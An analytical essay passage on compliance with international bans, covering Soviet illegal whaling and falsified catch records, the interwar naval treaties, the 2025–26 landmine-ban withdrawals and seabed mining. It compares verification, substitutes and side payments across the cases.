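Soviet inspectors could see all this, but they worked for the same ministry as the crews and received the same bonuses. An inspector's report from another fleet in 1968 listed 869 illegal whales but only 91 fines, totalling 1,540 roubles, or less than 2 roubles a whale. The 21 people fined paid an average of 73 roubles each over the whole season. Average pay in one fleet was about 300 roubles a month, so a 25 percent bonus added about 75 roubles a month, roughly what the average offender paid in fines all season.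 The captains and harpooners who were fined earned more than the average crew member. As with the Soviet biological weapons programme, detection made little difference because the loss from being caught, L, was so small.

### The hidden records

Whalers and scientists filled in a "whale passport" for every whale, recording its species, sex, length and place of capture. Officials then prepared a false version for the IWC. They deleted calves and protected species, and invented legal whales to account for some of the meat and oil. The rules required scientists to destroy the passports after a few months, but the biologist Dmitry Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 from one fleet. In 1993 Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, revealed the fraud, and researchers later found more secret reports in Russian archives.

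Ivashchenko and Clapham give these totals for the main species:

| Species | Antarctic fleets, reported | Antarctic fleets, killed | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
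| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 686 | 689 |
| **All species** | **185,768** | **338,336** | **169,615** | **194,177** |

The Antarctic figures cover 1946–86, and the North Pacific figures cover 1948–79. The last column includes an estimated 4,000 sperm whales for years with missing records.

Soviet fleets killed about 177,000 more whales than they reported. They killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two Antarctic seasons, 1959–61, and shore whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand then closed for lack of whales.

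The gap between the totals understates the fraud, because many of the reported whales were listed with the wrong sex or size, or never existed. In 1970 and 1971 the North Pacific fleets killed 9,011 female sperm whales and 5,725 males, but reported 1,789 females and 12,290 males. False figures like these convinced the IWC that whalers were killing too many males, so it lowered the minimum length to encourage them to take the smaller females, which were actually the ones at risk.

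### Seventeen years of delay

Norway proposed international observers in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union said it supported the idea but kept finding reasons to wait. It would not discuss observers while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention, or until five governments had ratified an agreement on catch shares. Then it wanted a bigger share for itself. It also asked for observers from communist countries only, and for the scheme to cover whaling stations on land. Japan also helped delay the scheme.

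Soviet scientists expected observers to make a large difference. In a secret report on the 1961–62 season, they noted that 60 percent of their Antarctic fleets' catch was illegal and predicted that with observers on board, the fleets would catch no humpbacks. The report is useful evidence because the scientists were advising their own industry and had no reason to flatter the IWC.

Other countries suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating. Whalers had seen Soviet ships hunting out of season. Scientists had fired numbered tags into two humpbacks, and the Soviet fleets returned the tags but reported that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. The Soviet captain Alexei Solyanik told Sidney Holt, a scientist working for the IWC, not to waste too much time trying to understand the Soviet data. But the convention had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Norwegian whalers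 discussed the problem in 1960, but nobody raised it at the IWC for fear that the Soviet Union would leave.

### What changed in 1972

Yearly catches show most clearly what happened when the observers arrived. The totals below are sums of figures in Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell's *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*.

| Years | Humpbacks killed | Humpbacks reported | Fin and sei whales killed | Fin and sei whales reported |
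|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–65 | 6,332 | 3,947 | 8,992 | 7,969 |
| 1966–69 | 234 | 0 | 5,371 | 9,927 |
| 1970–71 | 14 | 0 | 272 | 1,680 |
| 1972 | 0 | 0 | 312 | 321 |
| 1973–75 | 0 | 0 | 505 | 505 |

Observers don't deserve credit for ending the humpback hunt in the North Pacific. The IWC banned the hunt in 1966, but by then the fleets had killed most of the humpbacks they could find, and in 1971 they killed only one. *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* likewise concludes that the damage was already severe when the observers started work.

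The fin and sei whale figures are better evidence that observers made a difference. In 1970–71 the Soviet Union reported six times as many of these whales as it killed, but from 1973 its reports match its catches. The collapse of whale stocks doesn't explain this change well, because protected whales were already scarce in 1970–71, when the fleets were still reporting legal whales they hadn't caught. The IWC also introduced national quotas for the North Pacific in 1971, but these put little pressure on the Soviet fleets, whose quota of 700 fin whales was far above the 187 they reported that year.

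A change in the size limit is a more serious alternative explanation. In 1972 the IWC lowered the minimum length for sperm whales in the North Pacific to about 9.2 metres. Sperm whales made up most of the Soviet catch there, and many had been too small to take legally. If the fleets had been reporting fin and sei whales they hadn't caught to account for the products of small sperm whales, the new limit reduced their need to do so.

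The same problem affects the evidence from Japan. *What's the catch?* compares Japanese reports from 1968–69 with the true Soviet records. Japanese fleets reported that 97.3 percent of the female sperm whales they killed were at least 11.6 metres long, the legal minimum. Only 6.6 percent of the females killed by Soviet fleets were that long. The contrast remained when both countries hunted in the same area, so the Japanese whalers were almost certainly exaggerating the lengths. *Stretching the truth* makes a similar comparison for the Southern Hemisphere, using Tormosov's records, and also finds that Japan falsified its figures. The suspicious lengths became much less common after 1972, but by then the legal minimum was lower, so whalers had less need to exaggerate.

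The Antarctic catches are better evidence that observers stopped illegal whaling. The Soviet catch there fell about 7 percent a year, from 2,674 blue whale units in 1968–69 to 2,134 in 1971–72. In 1971–72, the last season before the observers came, the catch was still more than twice the Soviet quota, and the fleets also took 11,221 sperm whales. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that large-scale unrestricted hunting then stopped. A gradual decline in whale numbers doesn't explain a sudden stop. The IWC also replaced blue whale units with separate limits for each species in 1972, but Soviet fleets had ignored such rules for decades without outside observers.

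Some cheating continued. Soviet ships killed at least 17 blue whales in the eastern North Pacific in the summer of 1972. The Soviet biologist Yuri Mikhalev and his colleagues later described how the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* fleet would kill three minke whales and record them as two larger ones.

The observers on Soviet ships came from the Japanese whaling industry, and Soviet observers monitored Japanese ships. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, so some of its observers had a reason to ignore violations. Soviet officers also invited observers to their cabins for food and vodka while the crew brought illegal whales aboard. *What's the catch?* notes that one person could not be on deck 24 hours a day, so even an honest observer could miss violations.

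It is hard to say how many minke whales the fleets hid this way. Recording three whales as two conceals a third of the catch, but the Antarctic totals imply that nearly two-thirds of the minkes went unreported. Either the fleets also hid whales in other ways or the two totals don't cover the same years. If most of the unreported minkes were caught after 1972, the observers were much less effective than the other evidence suggests.

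### The moratorium and the lawful ways around it

In 1982 the IWC agreed to stop all commercial whaling, and the moratorium took full effect in the 1985–86 season. It is still in force, but the convention gives governments three lawful ways to continue hunting.

A government that objects to an IWC decision within 90 days isn't bound by it. Norway objected to the moratorium and still hunts commercially on that basis. The Soviet Union also objected to the moratorium, and had earlier used objections to escape lower catch limits and the protection of blue whales.

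A government can also issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and whaling under these permits is exempt from all quotas and other restrictions. Japan has killed thousands of whales under such permits since 1987 and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic hunt did not qualify as research.

Finally, a government can leave the convention. Japan withdrew at the end of June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also ended its Antarctic hunt.

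Because all these routes are legal, a country can hunt whales for decades with a clean compliance record. The routes also make illegal catches harder to spot. The fur seal treaty of 1911 barred unmarked skins from its members' markets, but the whaling convention has no such check on whale meat. *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* describes illegal hunting that continued under cover of research whaling and accidental catches in fishing nets.

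DNA tests could help to identify meat from illegally killed whales. Norway and Japan keep DNA records of the whales they kill legally, so a tester could check whether meat on sale comes from one of them. But according to Ivashchenko and Clapham, both countries refused to let outsiders monitor the records. Independent surveys of markets in Japan and South Korea repeatedly found meat from species that nobody could legally have hunted.

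### Does anybody still want the whales?

More countries might have left the moratorium if whaling had still been profitable. Margarine makers once used whale oil but switched to vegetable oils. Japanese people also eat far less whale meat than they did in the 1960s.

Russia offers a rough test of how much demand matters. Ivashchenko and Clapham point out that Russia could lawfully resume commercial whaling because the Soviet Union never withdrew its objection to the moratorium. Russia hasn't done so since the last Soviet fleet stopped in 1987, when whales were scarce and the ships were expensive to maintain. The government may also want to avoid foreign criticism, but low profits are the simplest explanation, and they probably account for much of the restraint in other former whaling countries too.

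One company, Hvalur, does most of Iceland's remaining fin whale hunting and has sold most of its meat to Japan. By mid-September 2026, whalers had killed 80 of the 150 fin whales allowed that season (Williams, *Iceland towards ban on whaling*, 2026). An unfilled quota is only weak evidence of low demand, since bad weather can also keep ships in port. The government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling, and a ban would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries that hunt whales commercially (AsiaOne, *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated*, 2026).

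Japan continues whaling despite low demand. Ivashchenko and Clapham call its whaling industry "highly subsidized" and attribute its survival to a small number of government officials. A subsidy gives whalers a reason to hunt even when customers won't pay enough, much as production bonuses did for Soviet crews. But they also compare these officials with the small group that promoted Soviet whaling, and their research received funding from an animal welfare organisation that opposes whaling. A better estimate of the subsidy's importance would require the whaling companies' accounts, which would show whether the companies could cover their costs without it.

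## When a banned activity becomes more valuable, do states cheat or leave?

Former whaling countries had little reason to resume hunting once demand for whale products had fallen. By contrast, the weapons restricted by the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 and the landmine ban of 1997 became more valuable to some parties. Japan secretly exceeded the naval limits and then gave notice to end them. Five European countries openly left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026. Rising demand for metals is also straining the rules on seabed mining. A Canadian company has applied for a permit from the United States, which never joined the treaty that sets those rules.

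### What it costs to leave

The formula for when a state gains by breaking a ban compares complying with cheating, but a state can also leave the agreement. It then gets B from the banned activity but gives up any side payment S and suffers T, the loss that the parties impose on outsiders. Leaving also causes a separate loss, E, which includes damage to the state's reputation and whatever it forgoes during a notice period.

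A party would do best by carrying on the banned activity, keeping the payment and escaping every penalty, which is worth B + S. Compared with that outcome, complying loses B − A, cheating loses p(L + S) on average, and leaving loses S + T + E. A party that cares only about these payoffs chooses the option with the smallest loss. The table uses the earlier starting values (B = 100, A = 70, L = 50, no payment) and assumes no penalties on outsiders.

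| Chance of detection | Loss from complying | Loss from cheating | Loss from leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 15 | 20 | Cheat |
| 0.5 | 30 | 25 | 20 | Leave |
| 0.5 | 30 | 25 | 40 | Cheat |
| 0.8 | 30 | 40 | 40 | Comply |

Better inspections discourage this party from cheating, but if leaving costs only 20, it leaves the agreement instead. If leaving becomes more expensive and inspections don't improve, the party goes back to cheating. It complies only when cheating and leaving each cost more than 30. If the value of the banned activity then rises from 100 to 120, complying costs 50, and even the party in the last row will cheat or leave.

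### Battleships, cruisers and Japan

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy each got about a third of the American total. Together the five countries had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025).

Japan accepted the smaller share of warships under the Washington Naval Treaty because the treaty also limited its rivals. Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought Japan could not win a shipbuilding race against American industry. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*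 quotes him as calling the ratio "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could build. So navies began building cruisers up to the size limit, and the competition moved from battleships to cruisers without anyone violating it.

Japan cheated on the weight of its new cruisers, as it reportedly did with the Atago. Rivals could count the ships but could not easily weigh them. Japan did not secretly build extra battleships, which foreign spies would probably have noticed, and it had to end the treaty to get more of them.

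The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also barred the parties from starting replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty allowed Japan about 60 percent of the American tonnage in cruisers with 8-inch guns and 70 percent in lighter cruisers. Japan then built four Mogami-class cruisers, which counted as light because they had 6.1-inch guns. After the limits expired, it replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

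A bigger fleet became more valuable to Japan after it seized Manchuria in 1931, because the United States might try to stop it from expanding further in Asia. Officers who resented the ratio also gained control of the navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

One party's notice ended the Washington treaty for all parties, so Japan's exit freed the United States to build as well. The other parties did not have to decide whether to carry out this punishment, which avoided the weakness Barrett found in many treaty punishments. It still failed to deter Japan, whose naval leaders no longer shared Yamamoto's view of the ratio. But Yamamoto was right about the building race. In 1940 the US Congress approved expanding the combat fleet by about 70 percent.

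### The shipbuilders and William Shearer

Unlike the Japanese navy, which wanted a strategic gain, American shipyards wanted orders. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the naval limits to cruisers, but the talks failed. Two years later a lobbyist named William B. Shearer sued the American shipbuilders Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri for $257,655 in unpaid fees. According to Time's *National Affairs*, Shearer said he had worked to "break up" the conference and the companies had already paid him $25,000.

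President Hoover condemned companies with a financial interest in warship contracts for secretly trying to influence the public and officials. The Senate opened an inquiry, where Shearer testified that he did not claim to have broken up the conference, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*. Shearer had a reason to exaggerate his influence when suing for his fees and to play it down before senators. Britain and the United States also had a real disagreement, since the British wanted many small cruisers to protect their trade routes and the Americans wanted fewer, larger ones.

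Shearer also took some credit for an American law to build fifteen cruisers. In March 1929 he wrote to the president of Newport News that a secret British document he had obtained had influenced the bill's progress through the Senate (United Press Association's *American Shipbuilders* describes the letter). It is hard to know how much influence he had, but the shipbuilders, who unlike DuPont had no substitute to sell, evidently thought he was worth paying.

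### Why countries gave up landmines and then wanted them back

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or pulls a tripwire, and it can stay dangerous for decades after a war. In the mid-1990s, UN talks produced only modest limits on mines because every state had to agree, including the heaviest users. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed those talks. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a complete ban, and 122 did so. The treaty forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten. They report on their own progress, and the treaty has no permanent body of inspectors.

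A public campaign that won the Nobel Peace Prize helps explain why governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but many of them also gave up little. Poland had told the UN in 1995 that it had stopped making these mines in the mid-1980s. Anti-tank mines stayed legal, so armies could keep using some mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and the United States argued that it still needed anti-personnel mines in Korea. The treaty did have an effect, though. Global Rift reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all.

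The war in Ukraine made mines look more valuable to Russia's neighbours. In 2023, dense Russian minefields helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2026). The mines slowed Ukrainian troops and channelled them towards Russian artillery and drones. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, found that the main cause of Finland's decision to leave the mine-ban treaty was a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics in light of the war. Politics in Finland and the United States also played a part.

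The five countries filed their withdrawal notices in the summer of 2025, and each left six months later. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) lists the filing dates.

| Country | Notice filed | Left | Plans for production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 | A possible option for the future |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 | None announced, but could start quickly |
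| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | December 2025 | Planned |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | January 2026 | Planned from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | February 2026 | Planned |

All five said they left because of the threat from Russia. But Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in, so the threat alone does not determine whether a state leaves.

Ukraine could not leave because the treaty does not let a party withdraw while it is at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. It argued that nobody could have foreseen the Russian invasion when Ukraine joined. International law allows states to suspend some treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances, but Delval and Rogers find the argument weak because this treaty is meant to restrain armies in wartime. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey by the campaign against mines, calls the suspension unlawful, and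 the other parties also rejected it.

Ukraine had probably already broken the ban, and hidden it poorly, before it tried to make its use of mines legal. UN News (2025) reports signs that it used mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States announced in late 2024 that it would send Ukraine mines that the treaty forbids.

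### Who profits from the new mines?

Finland's armed forces want to buy a million mines from Finnish companies for about €100 million. Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reports that about half a dozen firms could make them and that the government plans no startup subsidies.

Poland's plans are larger. *Exclusive-Poland to start producing anti-personnel mines to lay along eastern border* (Erling, 2025) reports that the state-owned company Belma was making about 100,000 mines a year, said it could make up to 1.2 million in 2026, and expected Poland to need 5 to 6 million. These figures include anti-tank mines, which Poland could always make. Polskie Radio reports an estimate that Russian forces used about 1,500 mines to secure each square kilometre of front. At that density, a strip one kilometre deep along Poland's 800-kilometre eastern border would take 1.2 million mines.

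The manufacturers seem to have responded to the governments' decision. Amnesty International's *The ghost of a century past. Anti-personnel mines are back in Europe* accuses Polish arms companies of seizing the opportunity, but it describes two of them offering to restart production just after Poland announced its withdrawal. They could have lobbied privately before then, as the American shipbuilders did through Shearer, but worried armies' demand for mines is enough to explain the decision. Belma's profits also belong to the state, so they are an unlikely reason for Poland to give up a treaty.

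Private gain may matter more if these countries later think about rejoining. By then, companies will have factories and contracts to protect. They may also have foreign customers, since Belma says the Baltic states are interested in buying its mines.

These possible sales also make leaving easier for the next country. Parties to the ban cannot sell mines to anyone, so a country that withdrew by itself might struggle to find a supplier. Finland has few foreign sellers to choose from because most of its partners remain in the treaty. Each exit increases the number of possible suppliers and reduces T.

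### Mining the seabed under another flag

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats minerals on the international seabed as the common property of humanity. Nobody may mine them without a contract from the International Seabed Authority, which represents the convention's parties. By 2025, the Authority had approved exploration but no commercial mining. That year The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, turned to the United States for permission to collect nodules, potato-sized lumps on the seabed that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

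The United States licenses seabed mining under its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, and the company applied through an American subsidiary. Like the slave traders who flew the American flag, the company could turn to a government outside the treaty, so it did not need any state to leave.

The Metals Company hopes to make a profit, while the American government wants a secure supply of metals. In September 2026 the government was planning to begin issuing permits within months, according to *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026). Other companies have also applied. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that one of them, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., passed an early stage of the review in June.

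On 30 September, conservation groups sued the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which handles the applications. They say it certified an exploration application from The Metals Company without letting the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 percent that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

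Even with an American permit, the company could have trouble selling its metal. The convention bars parties from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. If parties enforced this against buyers, it would work like the seal treaty's ban on unmarked skins. Without such enforcement, other companies would have little reason to wait for the Authority.

### Secrecy, notice and reputation

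A state that wants landmines has a reason to leave the treaty banning them openly, because mines deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them. Delval and Rogers think the announcements by Russia's neighbours are useful for that reason alone. Germ weapons work better against an enemy that has prepared no defences, so the Soviet Union had a reason to stay in the biological weapons convention and cheat. Secrecy can be useful even without a treaty. Japan hid the size of its battleship Yamato, which it began building in 1937, after the naval limits had ended.

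Some activities are also too visible to hide. A mining ship has to work in the same area for months and then sell its metal. Finland could hardly order a million mines from private companies and train conscripts to lay them without anyone finding out.

The landmine treaty's ban on leaving in wartime encouraged Russia's neighbours to leave early. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance of invasion. Mines would be worth 100 to it in a war and nothing otherwise, and the damage to its reputation from leaving would be 5 on the same scale. Leaving now is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5, or 5. If the government could leave on the day war began, waiting would be worth 0.1 × (100 − 5), or 9.5, so it should wait. If it cannot leave during a war and will not cheat, waiting is worth nothing, so it should leave now.

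The Washington Naval Treaty let a party suspend its obligations in a war that threatened its security. But a landmine ban with that rule would lapse just when armies wanted to lay mines. The rule also might not have kept Finland in the ban, because Finland would have had to leave long before a war to have mines ready in time. It had destroyed more than a million mines by 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, and will not start making new ones until 2028. Japan, however, could resume commercial whaling the day after it left the whaling convention because it already had ships and crews hunting under research permits. Destroying stocks and factories can therefore delay a return to the banned activity for much longer than a notice period does.

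The five countries leaving the landmine ban have faced few consequences so far. At their meeting in December 2025, the remaining parties expressed "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. Canada also regretted the withdrawals but blamed Russia. Campaigners have since written to the UN secretary-general, EU officials and foreign ministers to try to stop Finland and Poland from buying mines, according to *Painostuskampanja yrittää estää Suomen ja Puolan miinahankinnat* (Perttula, 2026).

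It is less clear whether they would have faced worse consequences for cheating secretly. The parties rejected Ukraine's suspension more firmly than the lawful exits, but they did not punish Ukraine either. Many sympathised with a country under invasion and might be less forgiving of one that broke the ban in peacetime.

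## Do substitutes, verification and side payments explain compliance across the cases?

Substitutes, verification and side payments each fail to explain compliance in some cases, so it is more useful to ask where each one fails and whether they depend on each other. Inspections would not have kept Finland in the landmine ban, because it left openly. Payments in sealskins did not stop Japan from ending the fur seal treaty. Yet the match convention and, among the big manufacturers, the CFC ban seem to have held without foreign inspectors, and neither agreement paid the firms that gave up their product.

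### The cases side by side

The table codes each case from the position of the people who had to decide whether to comply.

A substitute is "good" if it did the same job and cost at most about 5 percent more. It is "partial" if it cost more than that, worked less well or suited only some users. An ally's protection or another kind of weapon counts as a partial substitute for a weapon.

Verification is "strong" if outsiders could check the place where cheating would have happened, "partial" if they could check only part of it, and "weak" if they had to take the party's word.

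Side payments count only if they were given for accepting the ban in question, which excludes the civilian nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises to all its members. A trade penalty is a restriction on trade with outsiders or violators. "US only" means American sanctions.

A ban "held" if nobody has found large violations by the people in that row. A question mark means the evidence is thin or the entry is debatable. A case has more than one row if conditions changed or differed within it. Mercury and seabed mining are missing because neither has a clear outcome yet.

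| Case | Who gained, and how much | Substitute | Verification | Payment | Trade penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White phosphorus matches | Match firms; under 5% of cost | Good | Weak | None | Weak | Held? |
| CFCs, makers in richer countries | Chemical firms; 2.2% of DuPont's revenue | Partial | Weak? | None | Yes | Held |
| CFCs, smugglers in the 1990s | Dealers and garages; up to $2,000 a canister | Partial | Weak | None | Yes | Broken |
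| CFCs, factories China declared | Factory owners; unknown | Partial | Strong | Yes | Yes | Held |
| CFC-11 in Chinese foam, to 2018 | Foam makers and suppliers; unknown | Partial | Weak | Yes? | Yes | Broken |
| CFC-11 in Chinese foam, after 2018 | The same | Partial | Partial | Yes? | Yes | Mostly held? |
| Methyl bromide, United States | Growers; disputed | Partial | Partial? | None | Yes | Held, 12 years late |
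| HFC-23, since 2020 | Chemical plants; about €1,000 a tonne | Good | Weak | Few | None? | Broken? |
| Fur seals | Sealers; little for Canada, more for Japan | None | Strong | Yes | Yes | Held, then Japan left |
| Slave trade, Spain | Traders and officials; very large | None | Partial | Up front | None | Broken |
| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Generals and scientists; large? | None? | Weak | None | None | Broken |
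| Chemical weapons | Armies; little for most | Partial? | Strong? | None? | Yes | Mostly held |
| Nuclear weapons, most NPT members | Governments; often little? | Partial | Partial | None | US only | Held |
| Nuclear weapons, Iraq to 1991 | Government; large | None | Weak | None | US only? | Broken |
| North Korea, plutonium at Yongbyon, 1994–2002 | Government; large | None | Strong | Yes | US only | Held |
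| North Korea, secret enrichment | Government; large | None | Weak | Yes | US only | Broken |
| Soviet whaling, before observers | Crews; bonuses of 25–60% of salary | None | Weak | None | None | Broken |
| Soviet whaling, with observers | The same | None | Partial | None | None | Mostly held? |
| Japan's battleship numbers | Navy; large after 1931 | None | Strong | None | None | Held, then Japan left |
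| Japan's cruiser weights | Navy; large after 1931 | None | Weak | None | None | Broken |
| Landmines, Russia's neighbours | Armies; little at first, large after 2022 | Partial | Weak | None | Weak | Held, then five left |

Bans held, at least for a time, in nine of the ten rows with strong or partial verification, and failed in eight of the eleven with weak verification. The coding rule produces some of that pattern, because people who cheat in secret choose places that nobody is watching, so a secret violation almost always ends up in a row marked "weak".

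### Is any factor necessary or sufficient?

None of the three factors (substitutes, verification and side payments) is necessary or sufficient for a ban to hold. For each factor, some bans held without it, and others had it but did not hold.

The fur seal treaty shows that compliance doesn't require substitutes, since it held for nearly thirty years although sealers had no other lawful way to hunt at sea. HFC-23 is the strongest evidence against the idea that a good substitute is enough. A plant with an incinerator can burn the gas for about €1,000 a tonne. If the plant makes 3 tonnes of waste gas for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, burning it adds about €30, or roughly 2 percent, to the cost of making a tonne of refrigerant. Yet air measurements suggest that about half the gas may be escaping. If most of the missing gas turns out to come from some unmeasured source, HFC-23 will no longer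 be a counterexample.

CFC makers in richer countries complied even though other governments relied largely on those countries' own reports, which suggests that verification isn't necessary for compliance. The Soviet germ weapons programme is evidence against the claim that verification is sufficient, because it continued for about three years after a defector exposed it in 1989. Although the exposure didn't come from inspectors, they could hardly have revealed more.

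Most of the bans that held involved no payments, so payments aren't necessary either. Britain's payment to Spain failed, though the terms may have been to blame, since Britain paid before the full ban began. The terms are harder to blame in North Korea's case. Its fuel oil came in instalments and the reactors were conditional on inspections, but it still bought enrichment equipment.

Trade penalties, the rival explanation, don't explain compliance across the cases any better. Soviet whaling seems to have come mostly under control without them, while hidden Chinese factories made CFC-11 despite some of the toughest trade penalties in any of the cases. Those penalties mainly apply to countries outside the CFC treaty, and China was a member.

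These tests rule out only the claim that substitutes, verification or side payments are necessary or sufficient for compliance. A factor can be neither and still be a major cause, as smoking is for lung cancer.

### Comparisons within one treaty

The match convention and the Montreal Protocol involved different periods, industries and countries, any of which could explain any difference in compliance. Comparisons within one treaty deserve more weight because the members and most of the rules are the same. Following the same fleet or factory before and after a change is better still, since the people and their incentives also stay much the same. Such a comparison can still mislead if something else changed at the same time, as the size limit for sperm whales did in 1972.

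Verification has the most support of this kind. North Korea kept Yongbyon shut while it worked on enrichment elsewhere. Japan respected the limit on battleships, which spies could count, but exceeded the limit on cruiser weights, which they could not easily check. These comparisons show that cheats avoid inspectors, but not that inspectors reduce the total amount of cheating. The Antarctic whale catches and the emissions from eastern China are better evidence, because in both cases violations fell after outsiders began watching or exposed them.

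The best comparison for judging the effect of substitutes is between CFCs and methyl bromide in the United States. The government and the treaty were the same, but growers who used methyl bromide had worse alternatives than CFC users did, and the methyl bromide phase-out ran twelve years late. The growers didn't need to cheat, because they could lobby for exemptions. Chinese foam makers who disliked their substitute had no such exemption and broke the law. A poor substitute may therefore lead to legal delay or to secret violation, depending on whether users have a lawful way to keep using the banned chemical.

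The carbon credits for HFC-23 provide the clearest evidence on payments. Individual plants made more of this waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it than when they couldn't, so payments can clearly change what a factory does within months. But the credits rewarded destruction under a voluntary scheme, so they are weaker evidence on whether payments make anyone obey a ban.

A before-and-after comparison is much more likely to detect the effect of an observer, who boards a ship on a known date, than the effect of a substitute, which improves over years. Ranking the three factors by counting these comparisons would therefore be a mistake.

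The departures from the fur seal, naval and landmine treaties point to another cause, a rise in the value of the banned activity. The seal herd had recovered before Japan left, Japan wanted a bigger fleet after it seized Manchuria, and the war in Ukraine made mines look useful. Verification was strong under the first two treaties but made no difference to Japan's decisions to leave.

### Do the factors work only together?

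The model predicts that side payments won't secure compliance without some chance of detection, and that detection won't secure it if L, the loss from being caught, is close to zero. A substitute can secure compliance by itself, but only if it is as profitable as the banned activity.

In six rows of the table, there is a payment that the payer could still withhold. The ban held in the four where outsiders could check at least some of the activity, and failed in the two where they couldn't. Five of the six rows come from China and North Korea, so the rows aren't independent. If they were, a split this neat would happen by chance one time in fifteen.

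The cases also support the prediction that detection does little to secure compliance without penalties. Soviet whaling inspectors saw the illegal catch and fined crews less than 2 roubles a whale. The Soviet Union kept its germ weapons programme after it was exposed, and Syria lost little more than voting rights for using chemical weapons.

Two of the successes fit the formula less well. Soviet fleets faced no formal penalty once foreign observers came aboard, and China faced no fixed penalty over CFC-11. Perhaps both governments worried about their reputations, and China could have lost money from the Montreal Protocol's fund, but nobody measured those fears at the time. If the reputational part of L can be set to whatever a case requires, the formula can explain any outcome.

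Substitutes were seldom enough on their own. DuPont's were so expensive that the company needed a law to bind its competitors, and the HFC-23 figures suggest that even a 2 percent cost can deter compliance if nobody measures emissions.

### Treaties that ask for little

Downs and colleagues think that much compliance occurs simply because governments choose treaties they can easily keep. They illustrate this with a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts. Both make few mistakes, although one has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

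Downs and colleagues use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that standard, many arms agreements required little change. SALT II, between the United States and the Soviet Union, required real cuts in missile launchers and bombers, yet Downs and colleagues calculate that it let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent.

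Governments can also make a treaty easier to comply with through its definitions. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets, is less absolute than it looks. CNAS reports that Australia made sure the definition left out an artillery shell it already owned, which releases two anti-tank bomblets.

If easy treaties need little enforcement, their good compliance record does not show how much enforcement a demanding treaty would need. One way to find out is to follow one policy area as its rules get stricter. In world trade, either side in a dispute could once block a ruling against it. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings stand unless every member rejects them.

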